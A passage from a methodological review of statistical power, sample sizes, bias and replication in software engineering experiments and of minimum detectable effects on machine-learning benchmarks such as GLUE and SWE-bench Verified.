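The newer reviews do not measure power, but they do show whether researchers plan their sample sizes and how many people take part.

de Oliveira Neto, Torkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research*, searched 5,196 papers that five leading journals published between 2001 and 2015. They first read 161 papers from 2015 by hand, then built a program that looked for phrases typical of each statistical method. It found 1,380 papers with a statistical test and only seven cases of power analysis. All seven were post hoc, meaning that the researchers calculated power after collecting the data.

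The program's count of seven in 5,196 is almost certainly too low. De Oliveira Neto and colleagues warn that power analysis was harder to detect than other methods. When they checked ten papers that the program had flagged for it, four were mistakes, so they restricted the search to more specific expressions, which would also make it miss more real cases. Kitchenham and colleagues read their 13 papers in full, all from the same five journals and published between 1999 and 2017, and found a post hoc power analysis in five. Unless most of those five date from the last two years of that period, the program missed a large share of the cases. Its count is still good evidence that power analysis was rare.

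*Statistical Errors in Software Engineering Experiments* (Reyes, Dieste and colleagues, 2018), a smaller review that relied on human readers, also found that studies rarely planned their sample size. The reviewers examined papers from the International Conference on Software Engineering, the field's leading conference, for 2006 to 2015. They included the 21 papers they identified as mainly reporting an experiment, and a random sample of 30 papers that proposed a new technique and included a short experiment to evaluate it. Three reviewers checked each paper, and they agreed completely about sample size. Only one of the 51 studies, a short evaluation, had calculated how large its sample needed to be. The reviewers agreed only moderately about which papers counted as experiments, so they may have missed some, but a few more papers would hardly change the result.

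Kitchenham and colleagues found five papers with post hoc power calculations, which used observed power and so could not replace planning. They advise against the practice except when an observed effect is large but not significant. In that case, they would let researchers use the effect to choose the sample size of the next study. This exception is risky because a large estimate from a small sample is a poor guide to the true effect.

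#### Crossover experiments

Sample sizes have stayed small. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments published between 2015 and March 2024. In a crossover experiment, each participant works under every condition, and the order varies between groups. The median number of participants was 21, the mean was 31.2, and the largest experiment had 144. Most experiments used students.

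Whether 21 people are enough depends on how strongly each person's results under the two conditions are correlated. This table applies to a crossover with 21 participants, a medium true effect and a paired analysis.

| Correlation between a person's two results | Power | Minimum detectable effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 93% | 0.4 |

The median crossover experiment could therefore have much more power than the average test in the 2006 review, even with fewer people. If skill accounts for most of the variation between developers, 21 participants may be plenty for a medium effect. Such studies are hard to plan because experimenters rarely know the correlation in advance. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend reporting it so that others can use it, and warn that Cohen's guidelines do not cover repeated measurements.

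The gain from pairing disappears if researchers analyse the data as though each result came from a different person. Kitchenham and colleagues found this mistake in 8 of the 12 papers in their set that took repeated measurements. They note that counting results instead of people makes the sample look larger than it is, which raises the risk of false positives. They add that using the variation between people instead of within each person makes the noise look larger, which raises the risk of missing real effects.

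In a simple crossover, with one result per person under each condition, loss of power is a bigger problem than false positives. With 21 participants and a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two results, an analysis that treats those results as independent cuts the power for a medium effect from 59% to about 30%. It also lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to below 1%. Some of these experiments therefore had adequate power as designed but lost half of it in the analysis. False positives are a greater danger when each person contributes several results under the same condition.

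Frattini and colleagues found that the problem persisted. They included only papers that cited a 2015 set of guidelines on analysing crossover experiments, which recommend a statistical model that accounts for each participant, the order of the conditions and any effects that carry over from one condition to the next. Even so, 29 of the 67 experiments used a simple significance test. Researchers mostly ignored the differences between participants or only acknowledged them, and no paper modelled all four factors in the guidelines. Frattini and colleagues expect researchers who do not cite the guidelines to do worse, which is plausible, but they did not compare the two groups.

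Kitchenham and colleagues also blame low power on a design that divides people into four groups to vary both the order of the conditions and the materials. In the 25 experiments with this design, the median group had six people. But a correct analysis compares each person with themselves and combines all four groups, so power depends on the total number of people, about 24. Small groups still make it harder to check for outliers or unusual distributions, and they make the analysis easier to get wrong.

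#### Recent studies

Recruitment often limits sample size, whether or not researchers calculate how many participants they need. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension vs. Adoption*, ran three experiments in 2022 and 2023 on Neverlang, a tool for building programming languages. They recruited students who were available at the University of Milan and a doctoral spring school. They describe this as a common limitation in software engineering, where access to participants depends on factors such as course timetables.

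Broccia and colleagues combined the three experiments, and one of their main findings was that people who understood the tool better were not significantly more willing to accept it. Combining the experiments increases power, but a study needs about 85 people for 80% power when the true correlation is 0.3.

The evidence on how often researchers plan their samples comes mostly from papers published before 2018. Practice may have improved since, but one recent family of experiments is too little evidence to establish how common planning is now.

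### Experiments without human participants

Much software engineering research compares the scores of competing programs run on the same collection of code, without human participants. Reyes and colleagues sampled 30 short evaluations, and about two-thirds had no significance test to assess.

Defect prediction is a large area in which researchers train machine-learning models to predict which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, drew a random sample of 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023. Two people checked each paper for nine issues. They found 427 instances in total, a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. The number of issues per paper did not fall over the five years.

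The nine issues did not include low power, so these figures are not evidence of it. The total includes 82 papers with no link to their code and 50 behind a paywall, and neither problem affects whether an experiment could detect a difference. Other issues do concern the quality of the comparison, such as using a misleading measure of accuracy (68 papers) or not testing the model on unseen data (31 papers), but a badly designed experiment can still have high power.

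The audit shows that papers often omit the information needed to calculate power. Only 32 of the 83 papers where variation in results was relevant reported it, and even those figures mostly describe variation between repeated runs or different splits of the same data. But calculating power for a claim that one method is generally better than another requires knowing how much its advantage varies between software projects.

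A rough calculation suggests that low power could be a serious problem. The median paper compared five models on ten datasets. With ten datasets, a paired t-test has 80% power only if one model's average advantage is about as large as the standard deviation of that advantage across datasets. If a model is better by 3 points on average and the standard deviation of its lead is 6 points, the difference would usually not be statistically significant. The effective number of datasets may be lower than ten, because the audit counted new versions of the same system as separate datasets and many papers draw on the same public repository.

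Only 46 of the 101 papers used significance tests. These papers ran a median of 24 tests each, with a maximum of 704. If 24 independent tests at the 5% level compared models that were equally good, there would be a 71% chance of at least one significant result. Of the 46 papers, 28 corrected for multiple testing, and Destefanis and colleagues count the lack of correction as an issue in the other 18.

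Correcting for multiple tests lowers power. The Bonferroni method, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would require p-values below about 0.2% for 24 tests. With ten datasets, the advantage would then have to be about 1.7 standard deviations, instead of one, to give 80% power. Destefanis and colleagues recommend a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. More datasets would raise power with either method, if they come from different projects.

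The other 55 papers had no significance tests, so power in the formal sense does not apply to them, but the model with the best score may still have come first by chance. A typical paper in the audit reported three measures for each of five models on ten datasets, or 150 results in all.

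## Estimates of how many software engineering findings are wrong

Reviews of published experiments show how small the samples are, but not how many conclusions are wrong, because nobody knows which effects are real. Researchers can estimate that number indirectly from how many tests are significant. If power is low, only a minority should be, so a large surplus suggests bias. *Incorrect results in software engineering experiments* (Jørgensen, Dybå and colleagues, 2016) is the main estimate of this kind for software engineering. It found that significant results were about twice as common as expected, and its model implied a high proportion of incorrect results even under fairly conservative assumptions.

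### The estimate step by step

Jørgensen and colleagues began with a small survey of researchers about practices that can turn a non-significant result into a significant one. Romano, Fucci and colleagues (2020) summarise the answers in *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments*. Of the respondents, 67% had reported tests of hypotheses they formed after looking at the data, 55% had changed their rules for excluding data after seeing the effect on the results, and 69% had tried several measures or tests and reported only the strongest results. These figures don't show how often the practices changed a conclusion, since someone who did this once counts the same as someone who does it in every paper.

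The team then reviewed 150 randomly selected experiments from 2002 to 2013. Reyes, Dieste and colleagues (2020) report in *Publication Bias* that 51% of the statistical tests in these experiments were significant. The share was almost the same, 49%, in the older experiments that Kampenes and colleagues analysed. Shepperd (2018) notes in *Replication studies considered harmful* that 47% of the 150 experiments had small samples, with 25 or fewer participants or other units.

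The expected share of significant results depends on power. In *Conducting realistic, controlled experiments in software engineering*, lecture slides that include a 2015 talk on the study, Jørgensen (2019) estimated average power at about 20%, and 30% at best. The 2006 review had found 36% for a medium effect, but he thought true effects were probably between small and medium because selection had inflated the published estimates.

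His example starts with 1,000 tests, half of them on real effects. With 30% power, the 500 tests of real effects produce 150 significant results. The other 500 produce 25 false positives at the 5% level. Together, that makes 175 significant results, or 17.5% of all tests, which is about a third of the observed share of significant results. Even if every tested effect were real, only 30% of the tests would be significant.

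In the model, researcher bias and publication bias account for the surplus. Many combinations of the two produce the observed share. The one used here assumes that researchers turn 20% of their non-significant results into significant ones and that half of the remaining non-significant results go unpublished.

| What happens to the 1,000 tests | Real effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Significant without bias | 150 | 25 |
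| Significant because of researcher bias | 70 | 95 |
| Non-significant, published | 140 | 190 |
| Non-significant, unpublished | 140 | 190 |

The published literature then contains 670 results, of which 340 (51%) are significant. Of the significant results, 120 (35%) are false positives. Another 140 published results are false negatives, so 39% of all published results are incorrect. These shares match the figures of about 35% and 40% on Jørgensen's slides for a field where half of the tested relationships are real.

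For a field where only 30% of tested effects are real, the slides list 60% of all results and 45% of significant results as incorrect. These two figures are probably swapped. If both were right, about three-quarters of the published non-significant results would have to be misses of real effects, whereas the model gives 24%. With 20% researcher bias and enough publication bias to make 51% of published results significant, about 56% of significant results and 40% of all results are incorrect in the model.

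Jørgensen concluded that, in the best case, at least a third of significant results are incorrect. He was more cautious in an earlier Norwegian column, Simula's *Oppsiktsvekkende resultater*, which describes a 2013 calculation that as many as a third of findings from software development experiments might be wrong and notes that several of his assumptions were uncertain.

### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

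We cannot tell from the share of significant results which kind of bias produced it. Publication bias only hides non-significant results, while researcher bias creates new false positives. The table shows the percentage of significant results that are false positives in fields where power is 30% and bias raises the share of significant results to 51%.

| Tested hypotheses that are true | Publication bias only | 20% researcher bias, rest publication bias | Researcher bias only |
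|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 56% | 64% |
| 50% | 14% | 35% | 43% |
| 80% | 4% | 12% | 15% |

The same observation is therefore compatible with 4% to 64% of significant findings being false. A third is a reasonable middle value, but not a best case. Publication bias alone is a less plausible explanation, because it would have to suppress between 68% and 86% of non-significant results, and the survey suggests that researcher bias is common too.

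In this model, a significant result counts as correct whenever the effect exists, even if the estimate is far too large. A field in the bottom row would have few false positives, but at 30% power most of its significant estimates would still be badly exaggerated.

The assumed power matters as much as the assumed share of true hypotheses. Without any bias, these are the average levels of power that would make 51% of tests significant:

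| Tested hypotheses that are true | Average power needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 70% | 71% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 100% | 51% |

The 2006 review found average power of 63% for large effects. If most effects in software engineering were large and 80% of tested hypotheses were true, about 51% of tests would be significant, and there would be no surplus of significant results to explain. The 80% figure is not absurd, because researchers often test new methods they already have good reason to think will work. The assumption that most effects are large is less plausible, because selection has probably inflated the published estimates.

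Jørgensen's choice of 20% to 30% power is also partly circular. He lowered the power because he thought selection had inflated published effects, and then used the low power to infer selection. If we take the published median effect of 0.6 at face value, power is about 40%. With 80% true hypotheses, we would then expect 33% of tests to be significant. The observed share is well above that, so some bias remains likely, but much less than in his example.

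Paired designs also raise power, and so do one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. Neither is a sign of bias if the researchers chose the design and the test before seeing the data.

### Direct checks for bias

Reyes and colleagues looked for signs of bias in 49 experiments published between 2007 and 2016 at ESEM, the main conference on empirical software engineering. Only 179 of 480 tests (37%) were significant, and roughly half of the papers had at most one significant test. Such papers would be hard to publish at a venue that accepted only positive results. The 37% is close to the 38% that Kitchenham and colleagues found in families of experiments.

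The team concluded that publication bias does not strongly influence research at ESEM, partly because the 37% share of significant results is close to the average power of software engineering experiments. That comparison supports the conclusion only if nearly all the tested hypotheses were true. If half were true and power was 30%, 17.5% of tests would be significant, and publication bias alone would have to keep about 64% of the non-significant results unpublished to raise the share to 37%. The gap between ESEM and the wider literature is better evidence because it suggests that bias is weaker at ESEM, but it could also come from differences in topics or in how the two reviews counted tests.

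Some practices at ESEM could still produce false positives. Only 55% of the experiments stated a research hypothesis, and researchers ran three or four times as many tests as they had hypotheses. One-tailed tests were significant 66% of the time, compared with 45% for two-tailed tests. If all the tested effects were real, the extra power of a one-tailed test would raise the 45% rate to about 57%, so it doesn't explain the whole difference. Researchers may have used one-tailed tests where they had strong reasons to expect an effect, or some may have switched after a two-tailed test was not significant.

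The same team contacted 403 researchers for a survey, and 45 replied. About a fifth of those who answered the relevant question said they had at some point changed a two-tailed hypothesis into a one-tailed one, and about half of these got a significant result by doing so. But the most common reason respondents gave for leaving out hypotheses was that they were exploring, not confirming a theory. Reyes and colleagues find this explanation more likely than deliberate bias. It reflects better on the researchers, but the results are no more reliable, because twenty exploratory tests produce as many false positives as twenty opportunistic ones.

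The survey also gives a reason to distrust self-reports. In it, 86% of respondents said they include research hypotheses in their papers, but only 55% of ESEM experiments had them. The comparison is loose because not all respondents had worked on those experiments. But if researchers overstate their good habits, they probably understate their questionable ones, and the percentages in the 2016 survey may be too low.

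Romano and colleagues interviewed nine experienced experimenters for about an hour each. When asked about threats to the validity of their own experiments, none of them mentioned researcher bias. When asked about it directly, they said they believed it affected the field, though they had no proof. They blamed reviewers who reject negative results, pressure to publish, and inexperience. Nine people from the interviewers' own network cannot show how common the problem is. One of them thought researchers need not disclose that they formulated a hypothesis after seeing the data if earlier work supported it. A reader of such a paper would not know how many other patterns the researcher had looked for.

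Jørgensen showed how easily selective analysis of a small sample can produce a significant result. He set out to show that researchers with longer names write more complex papers, and took the first 20 papers from a search for "software engineering". He tried fourteen measures of complexity and reported two. After looking at the data, he also decided to count only surnames and removed two observations. Both correlations were about 0.58, with p-values below 0.01. With 20 papers, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so any significant correlation will look strong.

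A more serious example concerns models that predict the cost of a software project. Some use the costs of similar past projects (analogy), and others use an equation fitted to past projects (regression). Analogy was typically more accurate over all the studies that Jørgensen compared, but regression was typically more accurate once he removed the studies in which researchers evaluated their own model. Biased reporting may not be the whole explanation, because researchers may be better at using a model they built.

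According to Romano and colleagues, a meta-analysis of defect prediction found that the research group that published a paper had more influence on the reported accuracy than the prediction technique did. Groups tend to reuse their own datasets and tools, which could account for some of this influence.

#### Do weaker studies report larger effects?

Card and colleagues found no clear link between small samples and large effects in language processing. Groß (2020), in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, looked for the same sign of publication bias in cyber security, which is closer to software engineering and uses similar experiments with people. He extracted 431 tests from studies published between 2006 and 2016 and used each test's sample size to calculate its power to detect a medium effect.

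Tests with lower power reported larger effects (rank correlation −0.34). A regression line predicts an effect of about d = 0.76 for tests with 20% power and 0.26 for tests with 100% power. Power explained only about 8% of the variation in reported effects, so the line predicts the effect in any single study poorly. As an estimate of the typical true effect, 0.26 is much closer to Cohen's small effect than to his medium one. If effects in software engineering were similar, the average power of the field's experiments would be even lower than Jørgensen assumed.

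Part of the pattern would appear without any bias, because Groß, like Kampenes and colleagues, ignored the sign of each effect. If the true effect were 0.26 and every study were published, absolute estimates from studies with 11 people per group (about 20% power for a medium effect) would average about 0.40. That accounts for less than a third of the difference between 0.26 and 0.76.

Researchers might also choose small samples because they expect large effects. Groß thinks this is unlikely because the field has few reliable estimates to plan with. Some researchers could still have guessed correctly that an effect was obvious, but selection is the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

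Groß also compared the number of significant results with the number expected from the tests' power. Before correction for multiple testing, 54% of the tests were significant, and 38% were after a Bonferroni correction. The corrected number was consistent with medium effects but far higher than expected for small ones. Groß also reports an excess for large effects, but this must be a shortfall, because larger effects raise the expected number. Whether there is an excess therefore depends on the assumed effect size, as it does in software engineering. The comparison with small effects is more relevant because Groß's own estimate of the effect size is 0.26.

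Simula's column describes the same pattern in studies of pair programming, in which two programmers work together at one computer. Only the small studies found large improvements in quality, and the few large ones found a relatively small improvement.

### What a replication can show

Researchers who repeat an experiment to check its result have to decide what counts as agreement. Shepperd argues that for most software engineering experiments, the defensible criterion is so loose that almost any result meets it.

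The criterion he uses is the prediction interval, the range in which a replication's estimate should fall 95% of the time if both studies measure the same true effect and differ only by chance. It is wider than a confidence interval because both studies are noisy. If each has its own standard error, the interval is approximately:

original estimate ± 1.96 × √(SE² of original + SE² of replication)

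In the debugging experiment, the tool appeared to save 8 minutes, with a standard error of 7.3. If another team repeats it with 15 developers per group, the 95% prediction interval for their result runs from a loss of 12 minutes to a saving of 28. A replication in which the tool made developers 10 minutes slower would therefore count as agreeing with the original. With 100 developers per group, the interval still runs from a loss of 7 minutes to a saving of 23, because the noise in the original estimate remains.

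Shepperd calculated these intervals for three published replications, and all three agreed with their originals.

| Subject | Original effect | Prediction interval | Replication's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating project effort by analogy | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.53 | −0.10 |
| Adjusting effort estimates towards the average | −0.18 | −0.84 to 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Good design and understanding of object-oriented systems | 1.43 | 0.05 to 2.76 | 1.09 |

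In the first two pairs, the original and the replication found effects in opposite directions. He remarks that there is no "replication crisis" by this standard, but we also learn little from the results. In his simulations of a small true effect, 34% of pairs of experiments found effects in opposite directions by chance, and 49% did when the data contained some outliers.

Other criteria for agreement err in the opposite direction and make sound results look like failed replications. Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering*, simulated thousands of experiments on the same true effect. With 36 participants and a medium effect, an original and its replication would both be significant only about 9% of the time. Comparing effect sizes was no better, because the estimates ranged from −0.14 to 1.23.

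Shepperd concludes that replicating underpowered experiments wastes scientific resources and that researchers should combine studies in a meta-analysis instead. This is too strong if it discourages large replications. A replication with 100 developers per group provides little evidence about whether the original team was right, but it estimates the tool's effect with a standard error of 2.8 minutes, which makes its estimate far more useful than the original. The mistake is to treat the first study as the standard, as Santos and colleagues point out. They say they do not want to discourage replications, which supply the data that a meta-analysis needs.

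### Pooling small experiments

Pooling helps because the errors of individual experiments partly cancel out. In simulations by Santos and colleagues with a true effect of 0.5, estimates from single experiments ranged from below zero to more than 1, while pooled estimates from six experiments with 36 participants each ranged from 0.23 to 0.79. For a true effect of 0.2, it took twelve such experiments, with 432 participants in total, before the range of pooled estimates just excluded zero.

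The team also cites a real experiment, which a Spanish university ran five times between 2001 and 2005 to compare two ways of testing programs, with 27 to 39 students each time. None of the five runs found a significant difference, and their estimates differed in direction. The pooled effect was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16. This pooled result ruled out a medium effect, which no single run could have done.

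This calculation assumes that the true effect was the same each year. I², the usual measure of whether effects differ between experiments, was 0%, but its confidence interval ran from 0% to 78.5%. Five small experiments are too few to show that the effect was constant, even in the same course at the same university. Santos and colleagues therefore recommend a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments.

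The choice of effect measure also matters because software data often contain outliers. Kitchenham and Madeyski (2024), in *Recommendations for analysing and meta-analysing small sample size software engineering experiments*, recommend a measure based on the probability that a person in one group scores higher than a person in the other. They consider it a low-risk choice unless researchers already know how the data are distributed.

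Researchers can also run a family of experiments themselves. Unlike a meta-analysis of published papers, this gives them all the raw data and lets them include results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. *Analyzing Families of Experiments in SE* (Santos, Gómez and Juristo, 2018) found 39 families with human participants. Most had three to five experiments with fewer than 30 people each, or about 100 people per family.

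If the true effect is medium and does not vary, an experiment with 25 people in two groups has about 22% power, while a family of experiments with 100 people in total has about 70%. For an effect of 0.4, the family still has only about 50% power. Many families did not get the benefit of the larger sample. In 46% of them, researchers summarised the results in words, which gives no pooled estimate, and in some of these they used no other method. Most families also grew without a plan fixed in advance, and researchers often changed the tasks or participants between experiments. This makes it hard to tell chance differences from real ones. Outsiders can rarely redo the analysis, because only 15% of the families provided raw data and about half of those datasets were still accessible in 2018.

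### The missing large-scale replication

Psychologists have tested published findings directly by repeating the studies. The Open Science Collaboration ran high-powered replications of 100 studies and found much smaller effects on average than the originals had reported. The Many Labs project repeated sixteen findings in 36 samples with 6,344 people, and fourteen of them replicated. *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (2017) contrasts this with another series of multi-laboratory replications that mostly failed, and attributes the difference to the choice of findings. Even a well-powered project therefore measures only the reliability of the findings it selects, and measuring the reliability of a whole field would require selecting findings at random.

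No project of this kind appears to exist in software engineering. In his 2015 talk, Jørgensen suggested that the field should perhaps attempt one and predicted similarly disappointing results. Mapping studies that Shepperd cites found 184 replications between 1994 and 2012, but most experiments in the field are small, and a small replication of a small experiment provides little evidence about whether the original result was right. The largest family of experiments that Santos and colleagues list had 594 students in five experiments, enough to detect an effect of about 0.23, but it addressed only one research question.

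Recruitment would be the main obstacle. Detecting a true effect of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 200 people in a two-group experiment, so repeating twenty experiments would take about 4,000. If each person worked under both conditions and their two results correlated at 0.5, about 50 people per experiment would be enough, or 1,000 in total.

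## Test sets too small for the differences claimed on them

Machine-learning researchers rarely need to recruit participants to compare two systems, but they usually rely on a test set that someone else built. Every team that uses the same 500-item test set has roughly the same minimum detectable effect. When a field's typical improvements are smaller than that, most of the gains claimed on the benchmark are too small to confirm.

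### McNemar's test and power by simulation

When two systems disagree on many items, researchers can replace the exact coin-toss calculation in McNemar's test with a simple formula. If the new system alone is right on b items and the old system alone is right on c items, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's test compares two systems on the same test items. Its statistic is the squared difference between the number of items only the new system solves and the number only the old system solves, divided by the sum of those two numbers. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. Suppose that on a 500-item test, the new system alone solves 30 items and the old system alone solves 20. The new system scores 2 percentage points higher, but the statistic is only 100/50 = 2 (p = 0.16). If the same lead came from 15 items against 5, the statistic would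 be 100/20 = 5 (p = 0.03). A ten-item lead is stronger evidence of a real difference when the systems disagree on fewer items.

Card and colleagues simulated the 500-item comparison that had about 25% power by turning the assumed gain and rate of agreement into probabilities for a single item. With a true gain of 2 points and 90% agreement, the new system alone is right on 6% of items and the old system alone on 4%. They drew simulated test results from these probabilities, and the gains in the statistically significant results averaged 1.9 times the true gain. The method also works for scores that have no simple power formula, and they applied it to translation quality and human ratings.

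Researchers who use standard power software can easily plan for half the items they need. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) considers two systems that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes 1,028 items. Two common programs and Cohen's textbook formula return a figure for unpaired data, and a user who adjusts it for the correlation in the obvious way gets 515. A test set of that size would have about 51% power. Kotawala does not claim to know how often researchers make this mistake.

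### GLUE and BLEU

In 2020, Card and colleagues applied the method to GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tasks for evaluating language models. They used 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers to predict the typical gain. They also obtained the test answers of ten strong models to predict how often a new model would agree with the best existing one. For each test set, the table compares the smallest reliably detectable gain over the best model with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result.

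| GLUE task | Test items | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI (mismatched) | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was well below what the test set could reliably detect. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and SST-2 tests whether it can tell if a film review is positive. Card and colleagues suggested that researchers consider no longer using either to compare models. On the other five GLUE tasks, the claimed gains were large enough to detect reliably.

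Most of the papers had not reported a significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated what one would have shown. They predicted each comparison's gain, and the agreement between its two models, from all the other comparisons. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. The 46% is not observed power, because each prediction came from other papers' results. It may still be too high, since papers that claim a new best result probably exaggerate their gains on average.

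They checked the method on the leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test with 8,862 test questions. They used each submission's results on a separate validation set to predict whether the test set would have 80% power to detect its gain over the previous best model. The prediction was yes for 19 of 143 submissions, and 14 of those 19 (74%) were significantly better on the test set, close to the 80% expected. Three of the other 124 were also significantly better, but newer submissions beat each of them within five days.

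For machine translation, they examined BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU is calculated over a whole set of translations, so McNemar's test does not work. They used a randomisation test instead, which swaps the two systems' translations for a random subset of sentences, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate the differences chance would produce. With a typical test set of 2,000 sentences, power to detect a difference of one BLEU point was about 75%. This estimate is based on four comparisons of English-to-German systems with larger differences, from 1.3 to 7.6 points.

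### Benchmarks in use since 2025

By April 2025, companies that released language models mostly reported other tests. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) lists AIME and MATH (mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming) as widely adopted. Companies have also added benchmarks for AI agents, which work through a task with tools, and these benchmarks change quickly. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined 57 model cards, the documents companies publish about new models, from seven laboratories. The last of these cards to report SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, appeared in April 2026. In a typical card, only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version and set-up as the laboratory's previous leading model.

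Many newer test sets are smaller than MRPC. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) lists 198 questions for GPQA Diamond and 30 for AIME 2025. The table applies the 2.8 rule to these and four other benchmarks, for two systems that disagree on 10% or 25% of the items.

| Benchmark | Items | Minimum detectable effect, 10% disagreement | Minimum detectable effect, 25% disagreement |
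|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | out of reach | 25 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 9.4 points | 14.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.3 points | 9.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.0 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 3.3 points | 5.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

AIME has only 30 problems, so it needs the exact form of the test. If two systems disagree on 10% of the problems, or about three, the result cannot be significant, because significance requires at least six disagreements. If they disagree on 25%, power reaches 80% only when every disagreement favours the same system. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* notes that scores on these 30 problems move by 5 to 10 points between repeated evaluations of the same model. The table does not account for this variation.

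#### The top of the leaderboards

The gaps between the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified are much smaller than the table requires. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran McNemar's test on each pair of neighbours among the top thirty entries. None of the 29 differences was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. The median gap was one task, while the two systems in a pair typically had different outcomes on 61 tasks. At that rate, the smallest detectable difference is about 4.4 percentage points. Detecting a true gap of one task in 500 would take about 240,000 tasks.

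Dong and colleagues estimated a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points for the same benchmark. Their figure is higher because they compared every pair in the top ten at once and limited the chance of finding any false difference to 5%. The largest gap between neighbouring systems was 1.4 points, and first and tenth place were 3.6 points apart. They also found no significant difference between any two of the top ten systems on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line.

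The leading systems solve many of the same tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, which leaves 164 tasks to distinguish them. This overlap does not in itself reduce statistical power, but it is part of the reason the gaps between their scores are now tiny.

The top score on a leaderboard is probably partly due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the top score on SWE-bench Verified should be lowered by about 1.1 points to correct for this, which is more than the usual gap between adjacent models. Between 13 and 29 models could be the best, depending on the confidence level required.

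Adding tasks to a benchmark would not correct scoring errors. When Dong and colleagues used verdicts from a stricter set of tests, 17.7% of the median agent's repairs that had counted as successful on SWE-bench Verified failed. The correction reversed the order of 8 of 18 pairs of neighbouring agents in the ranking, but deleting the same share of successes at random reversed about as many. The order of neighbouring agents was therefore mostly noise both before and after the correction.

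#### Larger test sets and gains from training

Large test sets reduce the problem but do not remove it. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with 12,032 questions, and counted a gap between neighbouring models as resolved if it was at least 2.8 standard errors. Four of the nine gaps were not resolved. A gap of 0.91 points was resolved while one of 0.86 points was not, because the models in the first pair agreed with each other more often.

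In another set of 40 comparisons, between five models on four tests, 11 gaps were unresolved. These were all seven gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 gaps above 5 points were resolved. Kotawala acknowledges that this standard adds no information beyond the p-value for a single pair, because it depends on the observed gap. It is also stricter than requiring statistical significance.

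On a smaller test set, a gain must be much larger to be detected reliably. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with its baseline.

| Benchmark | Tasks solved, baseline | Tasks solved, trained model | Gain (points) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 4.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
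| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The largest gain is not significant because it comes from only 20 tasks. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro just misses significance (p = 0.059), but the analysis treats the two scores as if they came from different tasks. McNemar's test would give a significant result if the two models had different outcomes on fewer than about 300 of the 731 tasks, and a model and its own baseline are likely to differ on fewer than that.

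Benchmarks that split their items into categories have even less power within each category. *PolyRoute* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 322 items in twelve languages. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on only 3.6% of items on average. At the paper's strict 1% significance level, the minimum detectable effect is 3.6 points, while the largest gap among the five is 2.8. Each language has about 26 items, so even two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need a gap of 34 points for the difference to be detectable. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems by language.

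### Safety test suites

Safety tests have an added difficulty because the event they count may be rare. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests and a new version halves that rate, the old version will give about five unsafe answers on a suite of 520 prompts and the new one will give two or three. Chance alone often produces a difference that large.

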